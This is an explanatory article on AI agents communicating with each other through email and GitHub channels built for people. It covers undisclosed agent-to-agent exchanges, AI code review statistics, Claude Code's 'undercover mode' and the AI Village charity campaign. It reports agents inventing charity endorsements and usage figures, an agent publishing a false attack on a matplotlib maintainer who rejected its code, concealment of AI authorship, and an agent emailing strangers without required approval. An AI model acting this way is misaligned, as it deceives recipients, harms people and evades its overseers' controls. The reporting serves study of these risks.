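# AI agents writing to each other in channels meant for people

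## How two AI agents end up talking as if to people

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act and send messages without a person approving each step. People and companies use agents to write code, answer email, negotiate prices and deal with customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agent products. In six of them, a new email or a changed database entry can start an agent on a task, which it then carries out with no human involved.

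An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterpart is whoever or whatever it is talking to. Email, chat windows and code-review threads developed on the assumption that the counterpart is a person, but agents now use all of them. An undisclosed agent-to-agent exchange is a conversation between agents of different principals in which each side presumes the other is a person. This can happen without deceit if two parties each automate their own end and don't mention it.

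### One booking, step by step

In an invented example, a traveller asks her agent to find a room in Lisbon for the night of 14 March, for at most €150. The agent writes to a small hotel: "Hello, do you have a double room free on the 14th?" An agent also handles the hotel's reservations inbox, and it replies two minutes later: "Good evening! Yes, I have a lovely double at €145. Shall I hold it for you?" Anyone reading the thread would think a guest was writing to a receptionist.

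The message arrives in the hotel's inbox. The hotel's software, an ordinary program wrapped around the language model, copies the text into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The model drafts a reply, perhaps after requesting a list of free rooms, and the software emails the draft from the hotel's address. When the email reaches the traveller's inbox, her agent's software goes through the same steps.

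The model has little information besides its context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes the basic service as stateless, so the programmer sends the full conversation history with every request. (An option still in beta holds the conversation for a few minutes, so that only new messages need sending.) By the tenth email, the hotel's model has only the information about this sender that the software has put into that history. If nothing there identifies the sender as an agent, the model can only guess from the wording.

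The history comes in labelled parts. The system prompt contains the standing instructions an agent receives before the conversation begins. The hotel's might give the room rates, the tone to use and the largest discount on offer. The traveller's agent has its own system prompt, with her dates and budget, and neither model receives the other's. The messages follow the system prompt, and most are labelled either "user" or "assistant". Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and user messages come from outside. The software assigns these labels and may use the user label loosely. DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of a specification that OpenAI published in 2024, defines the user role as input from end users or "a catch-all for data" that the developer wants the model to have.

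The label on a sentence can change when one agent sends it to another. "Shall I hold it for you?" is assistant text in the history of the hotel's agent, but in the common setup it becomes user text in the history that the traveller's agent reads. Each model has the assistant role in its own copy of the conversation, and the other model has the user role. In some systems, the model instead opens the mailbox with a tool, and the email enters the history as the tool's output.

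### Why the user's place could invite deference

AI companies train their models to expect someone to help in the user's place. Anthropic tells programmers that its models are "trained to operate on alternating user and assistant conversational turns". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant a tool "designed to empower users and developers". In the Lisbon case, the model is supposed to help the traveller, but the text in the user's place comes from the hotel, which wants a higher price. A model that has learned to help whoever writes there might give the hotel's wishes some of the weight that belongs to the traveller's. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that training for conversations with humans may make agents too accommodating towards other agents, but it did not test this.

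This is a hypothesis, and the most closely related experiments have mixed results. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed a model another model's conflicting answer to a multiple-choice question. The model conceded more often when the rival answer came as a user's follow-up than when it had to judge the two answers side by side. The rival answer was thus one model's text presented to another as a user's message, much as in the hotel thread, though the experiment used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Casually phrased objections also swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the casual objections gave no reasons. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed more with wrong opinions introduced with "I believe" than with the same kind of opinion introduced with "They believe", and a counterpart's emails are nearly always in the first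 person.

More recent evidence suggests that it matters less whether a claim comes from the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, questions that they normally answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it. An unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but claims attributed to an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed them far more than the user's own belief. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned the wrong answer, the report swayed most models nearly as much as getting that answer directly from the tool. Whether the model expected its answer to be seen by the user or only by a private grader also made little difference.

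In these results, how well supported a suggestion looks matters more than where it appears in the conversation. If this carries over to bargaining, the hotel's agent would gain more by writing "our booking system shows one room left" than from its place in the conversation. The choice of model also matters a great deal. In a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it 78% of the time. Opus 5 was also harder to correct, accepting a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

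Mistaking the other agent for a person could itself change how an agent behaves. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models give more weight to a belief attributed to human experts than to one attributed to other language models. An agent that passes for an experienced receptionist might therefore be more persuasive than the same agent identified as an AI. None of these experiments tested this directly by running a live negotiation between agents of two principals and changing only the label on the incoming messages.

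### Four things that can happen in the thread

A reply loop is an exchange in which each message triggers another and neither side has a rule for stopping. The traveller's agent thanks the hotel, the hotel's agent answers that it was a pleasure, and the traveller's agent thanks the hotel again.

Shekkizhar and colleagues call it echoing when an agent drops its assigned role and speaks or decides as its counterpart would. For example, a traveller's agent looking for a room in Lisbon would start offering rooms.

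In sycophantic convergence, agents reach agreement by endorsing each other, without new evidence or real concessions. Sycophancy is the established term for a model's excessive agreement with its user, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) treats conformity among several agents as a parallel to it.

Norm drift is when what counts as normal in a channel gradually changes without anyone deciding that it should. If agents on both sides started confirming every booking three times, a guest who confirmed once might start to seem careless.

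### Three conditions for a full disguise

The Lisbon exchange is fully disguised if agents write at both ends, the two agents serve different principals, and each side presumes that the other is a person. Plenty of agent traffic doesn't meet all three conditions. When a company's own agents pass work to each other, there are agents at both ends but only one principal, who knows about them. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted an email he had received from a sender that introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". In that case, the recipient was human and the agent was open about being an agent.

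"Each side" covers both an agent and its principal, and the two can make different assumptions about the other side. The hotel's manager may know that some enquiries come from software, but if the agent's system prompt mentions only guests, the agent still writes as if to a person. Or the traveller's agent may notice signs of a machine in the hotel's phrasing, while the traveller, reading the thread later, assumes someone at the front desk wrote the replies. In the strictest case, both agents and both principals assume the other side is human.

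A principal can report what they believed, but whether an agent presumed it was writing to a person has to be inferred from its instructions and what it writes. In the hotel-booking experiment that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, the instructions asked both agents for a "natural and human-like" style and never said that the counterpart was an AI. A customer agent's reasoning sometimes mentioned "the user". This is only weak evidence that the agent presumed a person, because "user" is also the chat format's label for whoever sends the incoming messages.

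The distinction affects the remedy. A line in the system prompt can correct the agent's assumption, but the traveller won't see it, whereas a notice in the email can inform both. Even a plain notice leaves questions open. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email of 8 September 2026 in which the sender, "Christopher", disclosed that it was an AI agent on a platform called iLands. Kgomo still could not tell whether a person had used software to get in touch or the software had decided to write on someone's behalf, or who would be responsible for the exchange.

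Few documented cases meet all three conditions:

| Case | Agents at both ends? | Different principals? | Each side presumes a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (proposed code changes) written by one AI and reviewed by another | Yes | Often unclear | No, major reviewers use bot accounts |
| Agents' emails to charities | No, an automatic reply at one end | Yes | Only the agents' side |
| Laboratory agents in a reply loop | Yes | One laboratory ran both | No |
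| Two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon | No, simple programs | Yes | No conversation took place |
| Simulated hotel bookings | Yes | Yes, by role | Agents not told; researchers knew |
| Office market with bargaining agents | Yes | Yes | No, the staff knew |
| Tests that tell a model who its counterpart is | Varies | Varies | The experimenter decides |
| The email to Schneier | No, a person received it | Yes | No, the agent identified itself |

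The simulated hotel bookings come nearest, and there the researchers created both sides themselves.

### Why counts are scarce

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) calls interaction between machines a third kind of social interaction, after interaction between humans and interaction between humans and machines, and writes of "our almost complete ignorance" about it. Part of the reason for this ignorance, in disguised exchanges, is that whatever hides an agent from its counterpart also hides it from a researcher. To establish that the Lisbon thread was fully disguised, an investigator would need records from the traveller's software and the hotel's, both system prompts, and evidence of what each principal believed at the time, none of which the emails alone supply. Asking during the exchange would spoil the observation, since a manager who is asked may start to suspect that agents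 are writing in.

AI agents often give little sign that they are AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose this by default. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business. Six of the 30 identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's. An agent without documented disclosure may still tell people it is AI, but outsiders have no reliable sign to search for.

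Public code repositories keep better records than inboxes do, but a researcher can still miss both an agent and a person in the same thread. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, recognise agents by signatures, such as a standard line of text or a vendor-controlled account. They treat their totals as lower bounds because an agent may leave no signature. Human involvement can also go unrecorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, may inspect a proposed change without commenting.

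The known cases are therefore mostly agents that sign their work and exchanges that researchers staged, plus a few mishaps odd enough for someone to notice. Two agents that politely agree on a double room at €145 would fit none of these categories, so the small number of documented cases is poor evidence that such exchanges are rare.

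## Pull requests written by one AI and reviewed by another

The largest counts of agents writing to other agents come from GitHub, the most widely used site for developing software in public. Anyone can read its threads, and many agents sign their posts.

### How a review thread works

Anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project, even without permission to edit it. The contributor edits a copy of the code and saves the edits as commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with a short message. She then opens a pull request, a page that shows the changed lines with a title and a description of their purpose. The project's automated tests usually run straight away. Reviewers comment on particular lines and approve the change or ask for revisions. The contributor answers or adds commits until a maintainer merges the change into the project or closes the request.

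An agent can fill nearly any of these roles. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor write code and open pull requests on a user's behalf. CodeRabbit and Sourcery review code and comment on individual lines. Codex and GitHub's Copilot do both.

Suppose a contributor asks her coding agent to fix a date error in a calendar program, and the agent opens a pull request at 10:00. A minute later, the project's review agent comments that the fix fails in leap years. The contributor's agent corrects the code and replies, "Good catch, thanks." When a maintainer opens the thread that evening, the discussion is already over. An agent set up to respond to every new comment may even reply to its own.

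The contributor and the maintainers are different principals, each with an agent. But a developer can also run both agents on her own project as an easy second check, as the only principal. Threads from the two arrangements could look the same. The main review agents post from accounts with a bot label, but a coding agent may post from the contributor's own account, so a maintainer might well think the contributor herself wrote "Good catch, thanks".

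### Recognising agents by their signatures

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched for these threads in CodAGE, a public collection of GitHub events from coding agents. The version they used covers January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They could not rely on account names alone, because some agents post as their users and some quote text from other agents.

As evidence of an AI's involvement, the researchers accepted either a body signature, such as the line in which Claude Code credits Claude as co-author, or an account that only the product's maker controls, such as CodeRabbit's. They required a body signature for products like Claude Code, which can post under the user's name. They did not accept the name of a branch, the working copy on which a contributor prepares a change. Names beginning with "codex/" suggest Codex, but any user can type them.

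Under this strict standard, the researchers excluded 1,733,535 of 4,563,819 candidate pull requests (38%), nearly all because the branch name was the only evidence that an agent had written them. Of the remaining 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review from an AI agent. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, while 45,269 (1.6% of all agent-written pull requests) had a review from a different product. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

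Nearly all of this activity is recent. Cross-product cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 by the third, and same-product cases rose from 40 to 57,080. The rise partly reflects new products, since many autonomous coding agents only appeared in early 2025. The researchers left the final quarter of 2025 out of the comparison because its data were incomplete.

A few products account for most of the activity. Codex wrote about 70% of the pull requests that another product reviewed, and the most common pairing by far was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer. When a pull request got an AI review, the reviewer was the same product that wrote it about 96% of the time for Copilot and 0.5% of the time for Claude Code. Some same-product reviews may be a built-in step of the product.

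However, the products used in a review are a poor guide to whether the agents have different principals. A developer who uses both Codex and Copilot can produce a cross-product review without anyone else taking part. If an outsider's Copilot agent submits code to a project that also uses Copilot for reviews, the agents have different principals even though the product is the same. The number of exchanges between agents of different principals could therefore be higher or lower than 45,269. Products also don't correspond one-to-one with models, since two products may share a model and one product may run several.

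The median time from the opening of a pull request to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the two agents came from different products and 4.7 minutes when they came from the same one. The difference probably means little. Review agents work at very different speeds, from a median of half a minute for Google's Gemini Code Assist to 17.7 minutes for Copilot, and Copilot dominates the same-product group. Usable timestamps were also available for 79% of the cross-product pairings but only 32% of the same-product ones. The researchers had no human reviews for comparison, but few volunteers read new code within five minutes of its arrival, so a maintainer will often find an AI review already posted.

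The comment counts show no sign that products go easy on their own code. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, and Codex commented about equally on both. A small number of heavily commented requests account for most of the difference. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the requests for size or programming language, so the figures don't prove that products are stricter with their own code either. CodeRabbit suggested restructuring working code in 35% of its comments on Claude Code's requests and about 10% of those on Copilot's, but this may only mean that the two agents were given different tasks.

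These threads also contain little conversation, at least on the reviewer's side. In a sample of 35,248 CodeRabbit comments, fewer than 5% were replies to someone who had mentioned it by name, whichever agent wrote the pull request. Pull requests are therefore useful for counting encounters between agents, but less promising for studying how agents behave over a long exchange.

### Which agents and reviewers the counts miss

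The totals are lower bounds because some products don't add a signature, vendors can remove one, and a signature may disappear when a maintainer squashes several commits into one. Agents may also have written many of the pull requests that the researchers set aside. The undercount is larger for authors than for reviewers because the major review products use their own bot accounts.

The true share could be higher or lower than 8.8%, because missing authors reduce the number of agent-written requests and missing reviewers reduce the number of reviewed ones.

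Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call this pattern "closed-loop" review, but they collected only AI reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of the 248,641 pull requests. Leaving out human reviews doesn't make their counts too low, but we can't tell from them how often no person reviewed a request.

The study identifies agents by their signatures, so its totals include only agents that left some sign of their origin, though a busy maintainer might overlook a line at the bottom of a description. If the agent in the calendar example posted from the contributor's account without a signature, the totals would not include her pull request.

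### How often people take part

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues examined reviews by both people and AI agents. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests written by coding agents, and included only projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Of the 33,596 pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both.

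AI agents therefore reviewed about 35% of the agent-written requests in this dataset, four times the share that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. The choice of projects probably explains much of the difference. CodAGE has no such popularity threshold, and a project with 100 stars is more likely to have a review agent installed than a weekend experiment is.

Only some of the human comments in these threads assessed code. Duma and colleagues sorted 11,118 of them with text-matching rules, which agreed with their manual labels for 96.5% of a sample. About 28% of the comments steered an agent, with commands such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure" (a lint failure is an automatic warning about style or a likely mistake). Another 7% dealt with other automated tools. The remaining 65% counted as human review, but this was the default category and included "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so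 the share that assessed the code must be smaller. However, some of the 61% may have had a careful reader who left no comment.

The team also needed a comparison group of pull requests written by people, but the set labelled human included some by agents. They checked by hand any account with a bot-style name and any description that mentioned a product such as Copilot or Claude, then removed 1,044 requests. They also removed more than 1,100 comments by automated accounts that the dataset had attributed to people. A search for a few words exposed these agents, but it would have missed any that left no such words, so some may still be in the human group.

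### Whether review norms are shifting

The comparison group makes it possible to ask whether AI-only review is peculiar to AI-written code. Duma and colleagues compared the two kinds of pull request in projects that had both:

| | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Only AI reviewers, among those reviewed | 58% | 53% |
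| Only human reviewers, among those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Both, among those reviewed | 34% | 22% |
| Human comments that steer an agent | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an AI had written the code. About 35% of all human-written pull requests received only AI review, slightly more than received any review from a person.

The larger difference is in what people did once they joined a thread. On agent-written requests, they usually shared the review with an AI and used a quarter of their comments to tell an agent what to do, which they rarely did on human-written requests. In some of these projects, then, people now use review threads to operate software as well as to discuss it.

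This comparison covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether norms have drifted. It also doesn't control for the size or difficulty of the code changes. If agents get more of the routine jobs, people would comment on their pull requests differently even if norms stayed the same.

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 91% said their expectations of communication during a review had changed at least somewhat, and 74% called the change moderate or significant. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review than before AI-written ones became common in their projects.

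Most respondents did not reject AI-written code outright. They wanted a change of limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When they couldn't see such a person, some said they put off the review or gave less mentoring. These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited partly from projects already known to receive agent-written code.

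The new expectations depend on a guess about who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced, so they infer it from cues such as the description, the commit history and the contributor's replies. An agent can produce all of these. A reviewer who takes "Good catch, thanks" as a sign of an attentive contributor may give an agent the patience and mentoring meant for a person.

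There is also some evidence from behaviour. Afroz and colleagues, whose work the survey paper summarises, followed 294 repositories over time and estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This could mean that maintainers have become warier of strangers, or that strangers now send in worse code, which maintainers reject by the same standards as before.

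Some of the change is deliberate rather than drift. Hora and Robbes, also cited in the survey paper, found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. So only about 60 of the 1,000 projects had a written disclosure rule. In projects without a policy, habits can form without anyone choosing them.

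### More comments, lower relevance

The usefulness of an AI's comments matters more when it provides the first or only review. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that 29 review bots left on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, score each comment from 1 to 10 for clarity, conciseness and relevance to the changed code. The model's scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 200 comments. The comments averaged 7.0 for clarity, 8.7 for conciseness and 6.9 for relevance, and nearly all were polite.

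When a pull request had more bot comments, the comments tended to be less relevant (rank correlation −0.20) and the pull request tended to take longer to merge (0.19). A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship. Fatima and colleagues write that a high volume of comments delays completion, and recommend that bots post fewer, better-targeted comments.

That may be good advice, but the data don't show that the extra comments caused the delay. A large or difficult change gives a bot more to comment on, and would take longer to finish even without a bot. Delay could also lead to more comments, since a request that stays open for a month while its author keeps adding commits has more time to collect automatic comments. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare changes of similar size and difficulty, or cap the number of bot comments on randomly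 chosen requests.

Both correlations are also weak, and most of the pull requests had only one or two bot comments, so the study contains few threads in which a bot dominated the discussion. Comment quality scores were almost unrelated to the time to merge. Requests with more relevant comments were slightly less likely to be merged at all, perhaps because faulty code gives bots more relevant problems to point out.

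### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers required a person who understood the change to vouch for any new code. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the request responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for jobs easy enough for newcomers. According to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request.

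Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked through his past contributions and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and put his decision down to insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and kept sending pull requests to other projects. Shambaugh thought it likely that no person had told the agent to write the attack, but he didn't yet know who was running it. The operator later came forward.

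The reviewer was human, and the agent's involvement was not disguised. Willison thought the pull request was "clearly AI generated", and the account's profile hinted at OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The maintainers could enforce a rule about human involvement only because they could tell that they were dealing with an agent. Shambaugh wrote his reply in the thread mostly for future agents that might read the page, hoping they would learn how to contribute properly.

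### Undercover mode

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released a file that let outsiders read the source code of Claude Code. The leaked code was for the "harness", the software around the language model that connects it to tools and gives it instructions (Fortune, 2026). It included a feature named "undercover mode". *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this mode lets the agent add commits to public repositories without leaving a signature or other sign of its activity. According to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes another coding agent, commit messages in this mode leave out the co-author line and don't mention Claude or Anthropic.

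Some readers thought the mode was meant to protect company secrets. The security firm Trend Micro describes it as a guard against accidentally revealing internal information such as model codenames. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to test advanced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing either. Critics on the discussion site Hacker News thought the mode hid AI authorship. They pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would", Kilo reports.

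Both readings can be true. An instruction never to print a codename would be enough to protect it, and leaving out every mention of AI goes further. Anthropic might still have wanted that for secrecy, for instance to avoid revealing where it was testing a new model. Whatever the motive, a project's maintainers lose the usual sign that an agent wrote the code.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb count a pull request as Claude Code's work only if its body contains the signature. Duma and colleagues removed agent-written pull requests from their human group with a keyword search, which catches only those containing a word such as "Claude". Researchers could therefore leave a pull request prepared entirely in undercover mode out of a count of agents' work and include it in a sample of human-written code. If the project used CodeRabbit, two agents would be writing to each other, and only the reviewer would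 be labeled as an AI.

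## Charity emails in which an automatic reply became an endorsement

Outsiders can rarely read both sides of an email exchange, but they can partly do so with the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue goals on their own computers while the public watches online. In October 2025 its agents emailed dozens of charities about a website they had built. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, turned them down, probably with an automatic message. The agents then told other charities that Heifer was using the website.

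### How the Village works

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, reports that it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Staff add leading models as companies release them and rarely remove old ones. The agents in the charity campaign included four Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now well behind the best models.

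Each agent in the AI Village has a Linux computer with internet access, a Google account that includes Gmail, and a group chat with the other agents. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a cycle in which the model receives a prompt and chooses one action, such as clicking a point on the screen or posting to the chat. The Village's server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. Staff usually set a new goal each week and then mostly leave the agents alone. The agents therefore share a principal, and they know their colleagues are AI.

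A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so each agent also keeps a memory file. After about 40 actions, the software has the agent write notes on what to remember, adds them to the end of the file and starts a new session. The new session's prompt contains the file but not most of what happened before. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The file carries over from one goal to the next. An agent can also query another model that reads the Village's old chat logs, but it must first detect that it has forgotten something.

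### From a refusal to 100 million beneficiaries

On 20 October 2025 staff gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". This account follows the project's public timeline, AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which AI Digest warns may contain errors. The agents spent the first week compiling lists of benefit programmes and failing to publish them properly. By 27 October Opus 4.1 had a working website where people could check whether they might qualify for any of more than 15 programmes in six countries.

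The agents planned to promote the checker on Reddit, which blocked them. On 28 October they switched to email and, according to the timeline, contacted more than 50 organisations that day. The next day they found a polite refusal from Heifer, a few automatic replies promising an answer within five business days, and several notices that an address didn't work. They sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, citing Heifer as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that others value a product. The goal ended on 31 October with no charity interested.

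Three weeks later Tekofsky published the project's own investigation, *What Do We Tell the Humans?* Heifer had in fact sent two explicit rejections, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, from different representatives. The one to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. Kozobarich adds that this supposed validation went into memory to be included in all future outreach.

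Over tens of emails, the agents then made larger and larger claims:

| Agent | What its emails claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool "valuable", a senior director tested it, and it checked the loading speed (the agent o3 had done that) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were about to start using it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It had adopted the tool and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" |
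| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |
| Agent not named | Its teams were checking the eligibility of "100M+" potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90% |

The last claim comes from Kozobarich and the others from Tekofsky. GPT-5 sent only seven emails but also invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. But it had trouble getting into its email during the charity campaign, so it may have had little chance to repeat the Heifer story.

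The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks, including some for a later puzzle game campaign. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

The project's public timeline still repeats the original misreading, describing Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener". AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a collection of the project's logs for researchers, warns that the models writing summaries like this don't see what happened inside the agents' computer sessions. The claim probably came from the group chat, where Sonnet 4.5 had announced it.

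### Whether a person wrote the replies

There is little evidence that Heifer's reply was automatic. Kozobarich calls it "likely automated" without giving a reason. Tekofsky attributes the two replies to different representatives and doesn't describe either as automatic. The timeline lists Heifer's refusal separately from the automatic acknowledgements, but a model wrote the timeline too.

Two names don't show whether the replies were automatic, because a charity that gets many requests may send a standard refusal under the name of whoever is on duty. Staff may also choose the standard text by hand, in which case a person did make a decision, perhaps after reading little of the email. AI Digest grants researchers access to the dataset on request, so they could check the full wording in its screenshots of the agents' computer sessions. The hidden header fields that mark some automatic mail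 would be better evidence.

It is also unclear whether Heifer knew that the sender was an AI. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reprints an email that a Village agent sent to the programmer Rob Pike that December. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and the email ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system. If the October emails carried the same notice, anyone at Heifer who read to the end would have known that they came from an AI.

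Sonnet 4.5's conclusion was wrong whether the reply was automatic or personal. An automatic reply would mean that nobody had looked at the tool, and a personal one would still have been a refusal with no mention of a test.

### Why the claim kept growing

Sonnet 4.5 had just read Heifer's email when it mistook ordinary politeness for a sign that someone had tried the tool, so this first mistake was not a memory failure. The other agents then heard about the "validation" from another agent, and most of them had received no refusal themselves to compare it with.

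Memory could make such a mistake harder to undo. Kozobarich explains that when agents repeatedly summarise their notes, the doubts and reasoning tend to drop out while the conclusions stay. A note such as "Heifer declined, perhaps automatically, unclear if anyone opened the link" might shrink to "Heifer reviewed the tool". An agent that starts its next session from the shorter note has no reason to be careful and could easily turn "reviewed" into "found valuable". Tekofsky found a simpler version of this in o3, which often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data and later forgot that the data were fake.

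However, lost information can't explain everything. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and its own record that Heifer had said no. The software put the whole file into every prompt, but Opus 4.1 still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink". AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes a related problem in a newer agent, Claude Opus 4.7, and quotes the agent's diagnosis that "rules in memory don't run themselves". In May 2026, Opus 4.7 had sent other agents the same feedback twice despite a note telling it to check for duplicates.

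The agents also invented claims in their emails to journalists and podcast hosts about the puzzle game, where there was no reply from Heifer to misunderstand. Most of them kept to the facts for the first five to ten emails. After that, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a daily warm-up, Haiku 4.5 claimed that healthcare organisations across the country had adopted it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Sonnet 3.7 also made up usage figures, and its recorded reasoning for them was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

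This suggests that the agents would have exaggerated in the charity campaign even if Heifer had never answered. They were trying to persuade strangers, and successful pitches usually mention satisfied customers, which they didn't have. Heifer's reply gave them a real name to use. However, the same agents ran both campaigns and kept their memory files in between, so they may have carried over the habit of exaggerating. To measure memory's effect, researchers could give fresh agents the same refusal and vary whether their notes keep the exact wording.

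Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' recorded reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone. However, Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so. Such a search can miss intentions that an agent never wrote down.

Village agents have misread other signals just as hopefully. In December 2025 they sent strangers thank-you emails, most of which went unanswered, and a project summary by AI Digest (2025) says they interpreted the silence optimistically. Haiku 4.5 later mistook its own GitHub comment for a reply from an outside human, according to its profile page, AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. Models wrote both accounts. Tekofsky's review found that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from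 the start of the year, but warns against generalising because the Village runs one copy of each model and has no control group.

### What a human sender would probably have concluded

The Village had no human senders to compare with, so how a person would have read the reply is a matter of judgement. Someone who asks large charities for support soon learns that they send standard refusals. Such a person would probably have crossed Heifer off the list after reading that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. A beginner might have taken the polite tone as encouragement and tried again in the spring.

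People also exaggerate in sales emails, and a pushy founder might have written "we've been in touch with Heifer". Claiming that Heifer was using the tool to screen 100 million people would take much more nerve. The website had been online for two days when the refusal arrived, and any recipient could have called Heifer to check. A human sender would have remembered the refusal, known the claim was a lie, and had a reputation to lose.

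An AI assistant reading these emails might have been easier to convince than a sceptical charity worker. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that models give a lot of weight to claims attributed to credible outside sources, and an endorsement from a well-known charity looks like such a claim. None of the published accounts shows an assistant reading the emails.

### Rules for contacting strangers

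After the charity campaign, AI Digest didn't restrict the agents' emails until December, when Pike complained angrily about a thank-you note that an agent had sent him while pursuing the goal "Do random acts of kindness". The project then told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email. In a response that Willison quotes, Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, said they probably should have done this during the poverty goal.

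By June 2026, agents had to submit the recipient and text of any message to a stranger for staff approval. Staff approved a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. The rule works only if agents follow it, and Haiku 4.5, according to its profile, emailed several well-known academics without approval.

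Agents don't need approval to answer someone who wrote first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The second exemption depends on the agent correctly recognizing that the recipient is an AI. An agent that mistook a human receptionist for a booking bot could write to her without anyone checking the message.

### The answer that the agent couldn't read

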